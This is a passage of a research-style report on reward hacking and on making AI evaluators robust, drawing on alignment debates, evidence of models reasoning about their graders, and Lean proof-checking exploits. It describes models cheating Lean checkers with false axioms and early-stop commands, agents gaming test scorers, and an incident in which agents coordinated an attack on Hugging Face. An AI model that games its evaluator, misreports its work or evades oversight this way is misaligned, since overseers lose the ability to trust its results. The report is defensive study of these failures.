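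He also shows that strong selection magnifies small errors in the target. Suppose you draw random numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from a target of 0.499. With ten draws, the number you keep is below the target about 49% of the time. With 3,000 draws, it is below the target about 0.1% of the time and almost always close to 1. Changing the target to 0.501 makes little difference with ten draws, but with 3,000 the number you keep is almost always close to 0.

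Whether an evaluator behaves like this depends on how it scores. Suppose a policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted error 10% of the time and a rejected answer otherwise. If you draw eight answers and keep one that scored 1, or any of them if none did, you get an accepted error about 25% of the time and a correct answer about 74% of the time. Both have risen in the same proportion. An evaluator that gives only 0 or 1 can't score an accepted error above a correct answer, so drawing more answers won't change the ratio between them.

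An evaluator with an open-ended score can give an exploit a higher score than any honest answer, as happened with the false speedups on KernelBench. If such an exploit appears in 1% of attempts, the best of eight attempts is an exploit about 8% of the time, and the best of 1,000 almost always is. Training is not the same as picking the best of a batch, and the last section showed how errors can displace correct answers even when both score 1. But that requires some further difference between them, such as one being more common or easier to reinforce, and Garrabrant's argument alone doesn't establish such a difference.

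### An opponent that developers build themselves

In *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Pace (2019) worries about trained systems that are themselves powerful optimizers. A bridge built slightly wrong may fall down, but Pace suggests that a slightly wrong AI system could be more like a bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them until it can use them. Making such a system more useful doesn't necessarily make it more secure.

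His example is a prison whose staff give the prisoners work to do. If the guards watch one office, they can reward good work there and punish tunnelling, but the prisoners can still tunnel from a different office. Better monitoring makes the prisoners more useful without making the prison much harder to escape from.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that developers should try to avoid facing a powerful adversary. They might coordinate not to build one, or they might align systems only a little more capable than people and use those to help align the next ones. Shah agreed that developers would need a great deal of confidence in any detector meant to catch dangerous optimization early. But nothing would be working hard to defeat the detector at that stage, so a very low failure rate would be enough, and that is easier to achieve than withstanding a determined attack.

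A defender of MIRI's position answered that Yudkowsky also wants to avoid building adversaries and expects this to be most of the difficulty. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which sets out Yudkowsky's view, says much the same: "if everything goes right the AI should not be an adversary." Shah accepted the clarification, but the two still disagreed about how hard it is to avoid an adversarial situation, and about whether developers have time to use only methods that would remain safe after a sudden gain in capability.

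Arbital gives a logical reason why this kind of work is harder than ordinary engineering. A bridge builder needs to find one design that stands up, but the builder of a secure system needs to find one for which every available attack fails, and no list of failed attacks proves that the next will fail. For an evaluator, the available attacks are the outputs that the policy can produce in practice. These are far fewer than the possible inputs, but the set grows as the policy becomes more capable.

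### Why the training signal is the exposed position

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, examines which uses of a trained model are most vulnerable. It uses "main system" for the system that developers want to align and "helper" for any model that helps train or check it, such as a model judge. The risk that a helper is exploited depends on the main system's incentive and ability to exploit it.

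The incentive is greatest when the helper supplies the training signal, because the main system is then trained to raise the helper's output. FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning from a learned reward. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitation learning, in which the main system learns to match a fixed set of examples. The closest imitation learning comes to reward hacking is copying those examples too exactly. A tool that only audits the finished system is also rated low to medium. If developers use the audit to decide when to stop a run or change its settings, however, they select for systems that pass, which can put some optimization pressure on the tool.

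The adversary's ability depends on its computing power and its access to the helper, which can range from a general idea of how the helper works, to being able to query it, to having its full parameters. FAR.AI adds that the adversary may be just "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of updating a model's parameters).

Its evidence that learned evaluators are easy to exploit comes mostly from deliberate attacks, including one on the Go program KataGo. Researchers trained a policy to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo itself. The policy won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. Go programs should be unusually hard to exploit because their developers train them to beat opponents. But the researchers chose the target and designed the attack, so the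 result shows that a learner can find weaknesses when people direct it to. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training, where an honest solution may earn the same reward.

### Does training "think back"?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objects to using computer security as a guide to alignment. In security, an attacker studies the defences and responds to them, but the mathematical principles that determine how a training process behaves are not, in Pope's phrase, "thinking back". He accepts that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that security mindset would be appropriate once it existed. But he thinks the main research question is how to avoid producing a system that games its instructions, and he sees no adversary in that problem.

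Pope also argues that pretraining has made this problem easier. A model with little prior knowledge may learn any shortcut that fits its training examples, while one pretrained on a lot of text is more likely to learn the rule people intended. Pope's example is the language model RoBERTa, which came to prefer grammatical generalizations over superficial ones as it was pretrained on more data.

One critic agreed with Pope that training is neutral but argued that security thinking is still needed. Training searches possible programs for one that does well on a given objective and dataset. Someone who chooses an objective therefore has to ask what else would do well on it, just as a security engineer asks what else would pass a check. The critic also thought that few combinations of objective and data lead to an aligned system, whereas Pope is more optimistic.

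Another argument in the same debate is that a security defence fails only when an assumption behind it is false. Developers train AI systems to find out what is true, so a more capable system is more likely to discover which of the developers' assumptions are false. The fixes that coding agents copied from repository history are a good example.

Pope is right that the update uses only the scores, so it can't respond to a defence as an opponent would. But it does change which outputs the evaluator receives, so developers can't rely on an error rate measured on a fixed sample. Pretraining helps in the way Pope says, although the knowledge it provides can make the exploit easier to reach as well as the intended solution.

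### Agents that aim at the grade

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, accepts that an agent optimizing a grader's output is looking for inputs that fool the grader. In 2022, he and Garrett Baker concluded that developers should stop trying to build such agents, rather than try to build graders that could withstand them.

Turner considers an agent in which an actor proposes plans and a grader estimates how good each plan is, for instance how many diamonds it would produce. If the actor's only goal is a high estimate, a plan that makes the grader give an absurdly high estimate is better, by the actor's standard, than a plan that makes many diamonds. Turner estimated a chance of about 95% that developers will fail to train a grader that is secure against an equally capable actor, and still about 90% if the grader is somewhat more capable than the actor.

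Part of his reasoning is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that needs no deception. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the grader will overrate the highest-rated of three plans by about 0.85, and the highest-rated of 1,000 by about 3.2. A more thorough search therefore tends to select a more overrated plan. If some of the possible plans manipulate the grader, the errors can be much larger than random noise would produce.

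Turner compares two children to explain the alternative. A mother wants her child to work hard at school. One child cares only about what his mother would rate as hard work, and as he gets smarter, he finds more ways to get a high rating without working. The other child cares about working hard itself. He also evaluates plans and picks good ones, but he has no reason to look for plans that would fool his mother or himself. So Turner doesn't object to every use of a grader. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using a grader without making its output his goal.

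This argument concerns what a trained agent is trying to do, which Turner separates from how developers train it. A reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded behaviour, but the policy doesn't have to represent the reward or want more of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the well-known example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right without learning to want either the coin or the reward.

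Turner's estimates therefore do not measure how often reward evaluators will fail in training. A policy can make an error by chance that the evaluator accepts, then repeat it without looking for flaws in the evaluator. Lyu's policies came to produce lone brackets this way. A policy can also train for a long time on an imperfect evaluator without becoming an agent that searches for the evaluator's flaws.

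### Moving the problem inside the agent

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, doubted that giving an agent its own values avoids the problem. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and trains an AI to value diamonds directly. The AI's concept of a diamond may differ slightly from the programmer's. If the AI finds a clever way to make many objects that fit only its own concept, it will consider this a good idea, even though the programmer would call it an exploit. The conflict is harder to notice when the description leaves out the programmer, but it still exists.

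Byrnes also thought that Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. A grader that combines very many remembered patterns could lose a few of them and still work. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that "grader optimization" means the grader's output is the only or main thing the agent optimizes.

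Shah raised a related objection. Nearly every proposal he thought might help uses people as a source of information about what is good, then selects strongly for something based on that information. This selection can go wrong whether it produces a grader or a value inside the agent. The mother who tries to raise a hard-working child might instead get one who values difficulty for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. If Turner counts the chance that an agent tricks its grader, he also has to count the chance that training instils the wrong values.

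In Shah's example of an accepted error, a developer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards an agent for the plan that produced them. Training then strengthens the agent's tendency to choose plans that produce pictures. The agent no longer has to fool anybody, because pictures have become part of what it pursues. Turner's distinction between being trained by a reward and aiming at it does not rule this out, and an evaluator that accepted fewer errors would make it less likely.

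Turner answered that values can be slightly wrong without leading to disaster. If an agent loses one of several habits that lead it to make diamonds, it will make somewhat fewer of them. An agent that optimizes a grader will look for the most overrated plan, so one large error can be enough to cause disaster. Shah replied that a wrong value can also drive an agent's planning, and then it will cause as much trouble as a wrong grader. He also thought that a grader with errors could be good enough if the agent couldn't find them.

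Both sides were describing imagined agents, so the exchange couldn't settle how likely each failure is. Turner eventually summed up the disagreement as one about relative difficulty. He took Shah to think that either kind of motivation is hard to instil, while Turner thought it much harder to get a grader-optimizing agent to do good things than an agent with values of its own. Shah replied that he still lacked a clear enough definition of a grader-optimizer to say which step of Turner's argument he rejected.

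### Reward hacking as successful maximization

In August 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that "reward hacking" is a misleading name, because the policy is doing what training selects for. The reward function has a maximum that its designers dislike. When a policy reaches it, training strengthens the behaviour, so the policy gets no training signal that the behaviour is unwanted. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition of reward hacking doesn't require cheating either.

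Millidge describes the intended solution as metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway up a hill. Developers use earlier training to start the policy near the hollow, then raise the sides by patching the evaluator. He expects this to fail eventually, because longer and more complex tasks provide more ways out of the hollow and more powerful optimization explores more of them. People have to find and block each one.

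He thinks training a judge to keep up with the policy would help. But the judge learns what people want from a limited number of human labels and can't generate more itself, while the policy can get as many scores as developers are willing to compute. This is similar to the result of Moya and colleagues that even a complete record of training isn't enough to identify accepted errors without outside information about correctness.

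Instead of relying on a single better judge, Millidge proposes an arrangement that resembles a legal or auditing system:

- *Appeals.* An agent that thinks its task is impossible or its evaluator faulty can say so. It has to supply evidence that another component can check, such as the name of a missing file, and state how likely it thinks the appeal is to succeed.
- *Confessions.* After the attempt, the agent reports any reward hacks it used. It gets a separate reward for an accurate report, an idea that Millidge takes from OpenAI.
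- *Review.* A second evaluator with more computing power compares the confession with the first evaluator's findings. It adds confirmed hacks to an archive that only the evaluators can read.
- *Random audits.* People or expensive evaluators check some attempts even when neither the agent nor the first evaluator reported anything wrong.

The stated probabilities are meant to discourage frivolous appeals. The agent's penalty is the squared difference between the probability it stated and the result, which is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a failed one. If an appeal has a 30% chance of success, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.57 for stating 90%. The agent therefore does best by giving its honest estimate. To stop agents from avoiding the penalty by never appealing, Millidge would also force an appeal at random points and include some tasks that the developer knows to be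 impossible.

These rules reward agreement with the reviewer, which may not be the same as being right. If the agent, the first evaluator and the reviewer all miss the same kind of error, their probabilities can be perfectly calibrated to the reviewer's verdicts even though those verdicts are wrong. Millidge acknowledges that the design leaves open who checks the reviewer. Only the audits can bring in outside information, and only if the auditors can recognize the error. He presents the mechanisms as speculative and offers no experiment on the whole arrangement.

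### Models that reason about their graders

Most of these arguments predate good evidence about how trained models reason about their evaluators. In March 2026, Schoen, of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, reported such evidence in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In OpenAI's o3 and newer models, reasoning about how a task is rewarded, graded or monitored became more common over some stretches of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. It increased in games and tests of ability as well as in tests of alignment.

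A model can reason about a grader without trying to please it. For example, it might consider what the hidden tests check because the task description is vague and the answer would help it understand what the user wants. In the exchange published with *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that any capable model will consider where its input came from, so it isn't strange for a model to suspect a test. The other side replies that models do adapt their behaviour to what they think the grader will reward, and cites Højmark and colleagues.

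Højmark and colleagues give a model contrasting beliefs about what its grader prefers and measure how far its behaviour shifts towards that preference. This separates models that only mention graders from models that act on their beliefs about them. Apollo Research reports that the average shift was 33% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86% for a version that researchers had trained to hack rewards. Because that training was deliberate, the second result shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often ordinary training does. However, the unmodified model also shifted noticeably.

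These results count against Turner's prediction that developers wouldn't get agents that optimize a grader. He had also said that developers shouldn't design such agents. A model that moves most of the way towards whatever it believes the grader prefers resembles the child who cares only about his mother's ratings. It may still not meet Turner's definition of such an agent, because it could be following the grader as a means to something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before its alignment training, reasoned at length about reward and about what its developers would want it to think. The paper leaves open whether the model valued reward for its own sake.

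METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from each other, used a shared message board to coordinate an attack on the company Hugging Face over several days. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. According to the report, the agents put much of their effort into working out how their evaluation was scored and getting the scorer to accept cheating. The investigators had limited time, and OpenAI could redact their report, though they say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

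Agents like these belong in the last column of the opening table. They pursued a target over many steps without waiting for a reward after each one, and they shared what they found through messages, so the search could advance without any update to the model's parameters. By Pope's own standard, security mindset is appropriate here, because these agents were reasoning about how to get past the evaluator. His point about the update remains true, but the update was not the only process searching for a way past it.

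The incident also weakens an assumption behind FAR.AI's lower risk rating for audits, which was that a system facing a final check would know little about the tests and couldn't learn by trial and error. Agents that work for days and share their findings can learn a lot about a scorer even when they aren't being trained on its verdicts. FAR.AI did warn that a system with long-term goals and an understanding of its situation might try to fool such a check.

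According to the discussion of the report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent concluded that another's activity was malicious and decided not to take part. A model can know about an exploit without being willing to use it, as EleutherAI also found in its tests of Qwen. A developer who treats every model that understands its grader as an attacker will therefore be wrong about some of them. But an evaluator that works only if the model declines to exploit it depends on an assumption that Yudkowsky's security professional would want to remove.

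Millidge sees the incident mainly as a failure of the agents' environment. In his account, the agents faced tasks that were plainly impossible because necessary files were missing. They had no way to report this, and nobody noticed what they were openly discussing. An appeals process could have given those agents a legitimate way out and alerted the developers to the broken tasks. It would help less with agents that want to know how the scorer works, which METR found to be the main apparent motive. Those agents could study the verdicts of the appeals process too.

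## What restricting the evaluator's input can guarantee

Agents that study their evaluator may find assumptions its designers didn't know they had made. One response is to restrict what agents can send it. LangSec's *Language-theoretic Security* recommends, as its central advice, putting a full recognizer in front of any software that takes untrusted input. This defence doesn't depend on the agent's goals or knowledge, but how much it guarantees depends on whether the evaluator receives an answer, a program or the state of an environment.

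### A grammar for numeric answers

Suppose every answer in a set of mathematics problems is a whole number from 0 to 999,999. The policy writes its reasoning in one field, which the evaluator never reads, and its answer in another. The evaluator processes the answer only if it fits this grammar:

*answer* = 0, or a digit from 1 to 9 followed by at most five more digits

The valid answers form a regular language, so a small finite-state machine can recognize them. Each number has exactly one spelling, so components that follow the grammar can't read different numbers from the same answer. Only a million answers are valid, so for any given problem the developer can run the comparison code on all of them and confirm that it always returns a verdict.

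The grammar would have stopped several of the hacks described earlier. The AgentBench answer that replaced the grader's comparison function is not a number, and neither is the WebArena answer that listed everything from 0 to 999. The evaluator would have rejected both before comparing anything.

But 999,999 of the million valid answers to each problem are wrong, and the grammar doesn't affect which of them the comparison accepts. The checker that accepted off-by-one answers to problems with large reference answers would still accept 12,346 when the correct answer is 12,345. A policy could also guess, or learn a mistake in the answer key. A stricter grammar could exclude every wrong answer only if it allowed nothing but the right one, which the developer would have to copy from the answer key.

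A strict format also rejects correct answers in another notation, such as "1,000". This matters less in training than on the internet, because the policy can adapt. For example, the checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Developers can also prevent the policy from writing malformed answers. In *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, von Hippel and Miyazono mention a technique by Willard and Louf in which a language model drives a finite-state machine with a stack, so that the model can write only strings in the machine's language.

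### Why no recognizer can grade every program

A parser can decide whether a submission is well-formed Python, but not whether the program returns the median, because that depends on the program's behaviour. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly answer this kind of question for every program. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

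The proof reduces the question to the halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program returns the median of every list. Take any program *P* with an input *x*, and write a new program *Q* that receives a list, runs *P* on *x*, ignores the result, and then returns the list's median. If *P* finishes, *Q* is a correct median program. If *P* runs forever, *Q* never returns anything. The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem. For other properties, *Q* ends with some program that has the property instead of the median calculation. (If a program that never finishes already has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

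Developers can avoid the theorem by limiting the inputs a program must handle. If the lists have one to three entries and each entry is a single byte, there are 16,843,008 possible lists, and an evaluator with a time limit could test them all. With ten entries of 32 bits each, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ lists, so the evaluator can test only a tiny sample. For any finite set of tests, some program passes by looking up the tested inputs in a table and returns nonsense for everything else. Adding tests makes such a program longer and harder for a policy to produce, but never rules it out.

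A restricted programming language still helps with other problems. If the language has no operation for writing files, ending the process or replacing another component's functions, no submission can do these things, whatever it computes. A submission in such a language could not have tampered with KernelBench's clock. But the restriction would not have stopped Helff and colleagues' models from submitting lists of labels in place of general rules, because those lists were well-formed rules.

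### Valid patches with different histories

A coding agent's final patch can be well formed regardless of how the agent obtained it. Besides the copied fixes described earlier, *Maco-RL* documents an agent that recovered its target code from a parallel source directory and then repaired the resulting import errors. Restricting the form of the final state cannot distinguish such a trajectory from honest work that ends in the same state.

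*Maco-RL* instead changed what the agent could reach, removing the revealing history, the build files, the installed copies of the project and the parallel directories. *Beam Model Technical Report* also removed later history, and it compared attempts at the same task to find nearly identical patches with different grades. Removing leaked answers is worthwhile because agents can exploit them so reliably. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted several kinds of hack in test environments. Reading a planted solution file consistently improved an agent's results, whereas planted logical bugs helped only in some environments.

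An evaluator could also read a log of the agent's actions, as long as the agent can't edit the log. A recognizer could then enforce a rule such as "never run a command that displays the project's history". But a rule about commands has to cover every way of getting the answer, and Gui's models tried several.

### Form and merit

Full recognition guarantees that every submission the evaluator accepts is well-formed. It does not guarantee that those submissions are correct, which is what the reward is supposed to depend on. Narrowing the set of well-formed submissions prevents the evaluator from accepting an incorrect one only if the narrower set happens to exclude it.

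LangSec work on AI has concentrated on form. Von Hippel and Miyazono discuss structured outputs, which follow a fixed format so that other software can parse them, and tool use, in which a model's output triggers an action. A hosting company told them that about 21% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls. In their main scenario, a hacker's input makes a model produce a malformed object or a harmful command. They recommend strict types, sandboxes, and enforced policies, such as never letting a database tool delete data.

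Von Hippel and Miyazono note that training can give a system goals that conflict with security, but they don't discuss rewards. In their examples, outputs do harm through the software that receives them, whereas in training an output can do harm just by getting a high score, even when the scoring software works perfectly. They also propose formalizing a system's goals and checking its output against them. An evaluator built this way would need a formal definition of success, which is available more often in mathematics than in most other fields.

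### Checking a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A developer who uses Lean as an evaluator supplies a formal statement, and the policy submits a proof script. Lean runs the script to build a complete formal proof, and its kernel, a comparatively small component, checks every step against the rules of logic.

A proof can be checked mechanically, even if finding it took great ingenuity. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a proof's validity depends on its text and not on the behaviour of a program. Any text with the right form is a proof of the stated theorem, so checking the form is enough to establish that the theorem has been proved. Bugs in the tools that search for proofs do no harm as long as the proof checker's kernel checks what they produce.

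The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The strictest procedure for checking these uses a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and exports it in a simple format. Outside the sandbox, comparator then validates that format, runs the kernel on the proof, and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy. The user still has to rely on the logic, the kernel, comparator, the sandbox and the trusted statement.

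### Cheating around the kernel

Evaluators used in training have often been less strict. Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a model with 560 billion parameters to write Lean proofs. The reward required that Lean compile the file and that the target theorem still be in it, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem. Around step 80, the share of accepted proofs shot up. The team found nine ways of cheating, wrote a stricter parser to detect them, and resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They then tested both versions on 1,024 training problems:

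| Requirement, added one at a time | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| The target theorem is unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| The parser finds no cheating | 27.9% | 48.7% |

If the parser's verdicts are right, 71% of the first model's proofs that the old reward accepted were invalid. The repaired model produced many more valid proofs, but 29% of its proofs that met the old requirements still failed the new one.

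The policy cheated by declaring a new axiom from which anything follows, or by redefining a concept that the theorem used. Both misuse intended features, because Lean lets users declare axioms and define concepts. The policy also learned to insert a command that makes Lean stop reading before it reaches the theorem. As with the submissions that ended the test process early, the evaluator then reports success without having checked anything.

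DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, exploited a bug in Lean. Lean normally warns about any theorem that depends on "sorry", its placeholder for a missing proof, but in versions before 4.20, one search command could leave such a gap without triggering the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three of the model's claimed proofs depended on this bug.

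Vamshi and Yang (2026) later found more incomplete proofs. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, they used Lean's verdicts to guide a tree search and then checked every compiled proof. With 32 attempts per problem on a benchmark of university competition problems, the smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model produced 4 incomplete proofs by ordinary sampling and 11 by tree search. With 128 attempts, it produced 8 and 19. Vamshi and Yang don't conclude that tree search causes more incomplete proofs.

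All of these incomplete proofs compiled, and a search of their text for the word "sorry" found nothing. But Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, and for these proofs the list included the placeholder. The text search and Lean gave different results for the same file, a mismatch like the one between the certificate authorities and browsers.

Other failures came from files that a checker read without validating them. lean4checker runs stored proofs through the kernel again but assumes that the files are correctly structured. Users in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) discuss a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited this assumption to get past it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another, which exploited a bug outside the kernel, in the function that Lean uses to cut up strings. Lean's editor displayed the usual check marks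 next to that proof. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and a computer could confirm 398 of them as real faults, such as false theorems, unsound axioms, and theorems whose assumptions contradict each other. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove but has no content, because anything follows from a contradiction.

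Lean's arithmetic is a common source of such faults. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and it defines division by zero as 0. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something different in Lean.

A faulty statement can make a problem harder or easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two models on 20 unprovable statements, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In training, an unprovable statement would leave exploits as the only way to earn a reward. An error made a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős easier, because the formal statement was weaker than he had intended. The AI system Aristotle solved that version on its own, and nobody had noticed the mistake until it found a trivial proof.

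*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a nonempty compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded one) attains its maximum. The first is faithful. The second omits the word "nonempty", which makes it false. The third is trivially true because it lets each point be compared with itself. Current translation systems accept all three.

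Some of these faults can be detected without knowing what the statement should mean. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a check that replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and tests whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof never used the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory. The check was a response to a statement about the zeros of certain functions. The statement's assumptions couldn't all be true, but its translation back into ordinary language had seemed faithful.

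The problem is worse when the policy also writes the formal statement. *FaithformBench* (2026) asked models to translate mathematical steps that contained deliberate errors. One step wrongly equated 1/(*n*² + 5*n* + 4) with 1/((*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)). A model translated it using natural numbers, for which Lean rounds both fractions down to 0, and so produced a valid proof in Lean even though the original step is wrong.

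A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to confirm. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors. A developer who rewarded the written argument because the Lean proof was valid would have rewarded an incorrect argument.

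Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. For example, an estimate that requires four additional derivatives in the written version requires five in Lean. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but doesn't confirm every step of the written proof. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than the halting problem.

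### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two kernel bugs within a week. Patrick Hulin had found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The notes for Lean 4.32.1 (2026) say that it didn't affect comparator, because an attacker needed a program running in the same process as the kernel. The other bug could be exploited even through comparator, according to the notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026). With that bug, the kernel didn't check one argument in certain type definitions, so a malformed argument could make it accept a proof of any statement.

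Ramana Kumar had used this second bug, with AI assistance, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. An older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the same file. The developers' postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel had missed but had a different bug, and the file exploited both. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its developers had adapted that part from the original code. An additional checker therefore adds protection only if it has different bugs and its users keep it up to date.

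The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) list five bugs that made the kernel or the code around it unsound, including the two from July, and a sixth that may have done so. Two of the five affected comparator. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, describes one attack of this kind as a type confusion, in which the kernel treats a value of one type as another. Dullien's linked-list attack was similar, because the server read the attacker's secret as a password. The kernel attack is a weird-machine exploit by the earlier criterion.

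A checker can also fail by relying on information that comes with the proof. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* supplies a false rule for recursion on natural numbers. A correct checker derives the rule independently and rejects the file, but one that compares the supplied rule with itself will accept a proof of a contradiction.

People looking for bugs found the July flaws, whereas the hacks by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and LongCat-Flash-Prover bypassed the kernel. A policy in training would have to produce exactly the right kind of malformed definition before any reward could reinforce it. But models helped people find these flaws, and those models could find such an exploit more easily if developers trained them against the same kernel.

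### What a valid proof leaves out

Computer scientists considered relying on proofs from untrusted sources long before anyone trained language models on proofs. Necula proposed in *Proof-Carrying Code* that the supplier of a program attach a proof that the program obeys the host's safety policy, so that the host only has to check the proof. Appel asked in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* who would verify the verifier, and recommended the smallest possible set of axioms and the simplest possible verifier.

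In 2014, Vanegue warned that a program with a valid proof can still perform additional computation. Necula's method checks that certain conditions hold at chosen points in a program. A different program can satisfy those conditions at the same points but do something else in between, which Vanegue calls proof aliasing. Requiring each proof to fit only one program would prevent this, but it would also force programs with identical behaviour to have different proofs. Proofs also depend on a simplified model of the computer, and an attacker can use whatever the model omits.

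A proof checker establishes only that a theorem holds in its formal model. That is enough in pure mathematics, but a program can have effects that the model leaves out. Suppose an evaluator accepts a median function only with a proof that it returns the median of every list. Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm for deciding whether a program does this, but the evaluator doesn't need one, because the policy supplies the proof and the evaluator can reject correct programs that lack one. A program that just returns the middle entry of an unsorted list would no longer pass. But if the formal model doesn't include files, a function with a valid proof could still overwrite the evaluator's reward file when run.

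Proofs have left similar gaps in ordinary software. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes fuzzing lean-zip, a formally verified program for compressed files. The fuzzer found that the archive parser, which the proofs didn't cover, read a size from the file and requested that much data without checking whether the size was possible. It also found a memory overflow in the software that runs Lean programs, which a crafted 156-byte file could trigger. A parser that followed LangSec's advice would have rejected the impossible size before using it.

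## Testing evaluators by attacking them

A fuzzer found the faults in lean-zip because it ran the whole program, including the parts that no proof covered. Developers can similarly test a reward evaluator by trying to earn its reward without doing the task. Each success reveals a case where the evaluator wrongly gives reward, which they can fix before training reinforces it.

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues reported an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They gave three frontier models the task descriptions but not the evaluators' code, and told them to pass each task without solving it. Models told to cheat sometimes solve the task anyway, so a model judge reviewed the passing attempts and classified 75% of them as hacks. The models hacked 323 tasks, or 16%. An October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*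 (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), put the number of hacked tasks at 409 of 1,860, or 22%.

Many tasks had several separate weaknesses. One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Its evaluator relied on the system's list of installed packages, its running processes and a program that reports resolutions, and agents found a way to pass by faking each of these.

### The hacker-fixer loop

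Because one repair leaves the other weaknesses in place, Zhong and colleagues alternate attacks and repairs, with a different role at each step:

1. *Attack.* A hacker has up to three tries to earn the full reward without solving the task, and sees a summary of its failed tries. If all three fail, the loop ends and the task counts as robust against this hacker.
2. *Patch.* A fixer gets the successful attempt and edits a copy of the evaluator to reject it. If the fixer decides that the attempt really solved the task, it changes nothing.
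3. *Validate.* A solver attempts the task honestly with the patched evaluator. If it passes, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten rounds. In the first eight, the hacker can read the evaluator's code, which helps a weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without it. Tasks that use the same evaluation software share patches.

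Gemini 3 Flash served as both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluators against stronger models, which could not see the code. They also gave these models descriptions of exploits that other people had published.

| Benchmark and attacker | Successful attacks before | After |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
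| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with published exploits | 50% | 39% |

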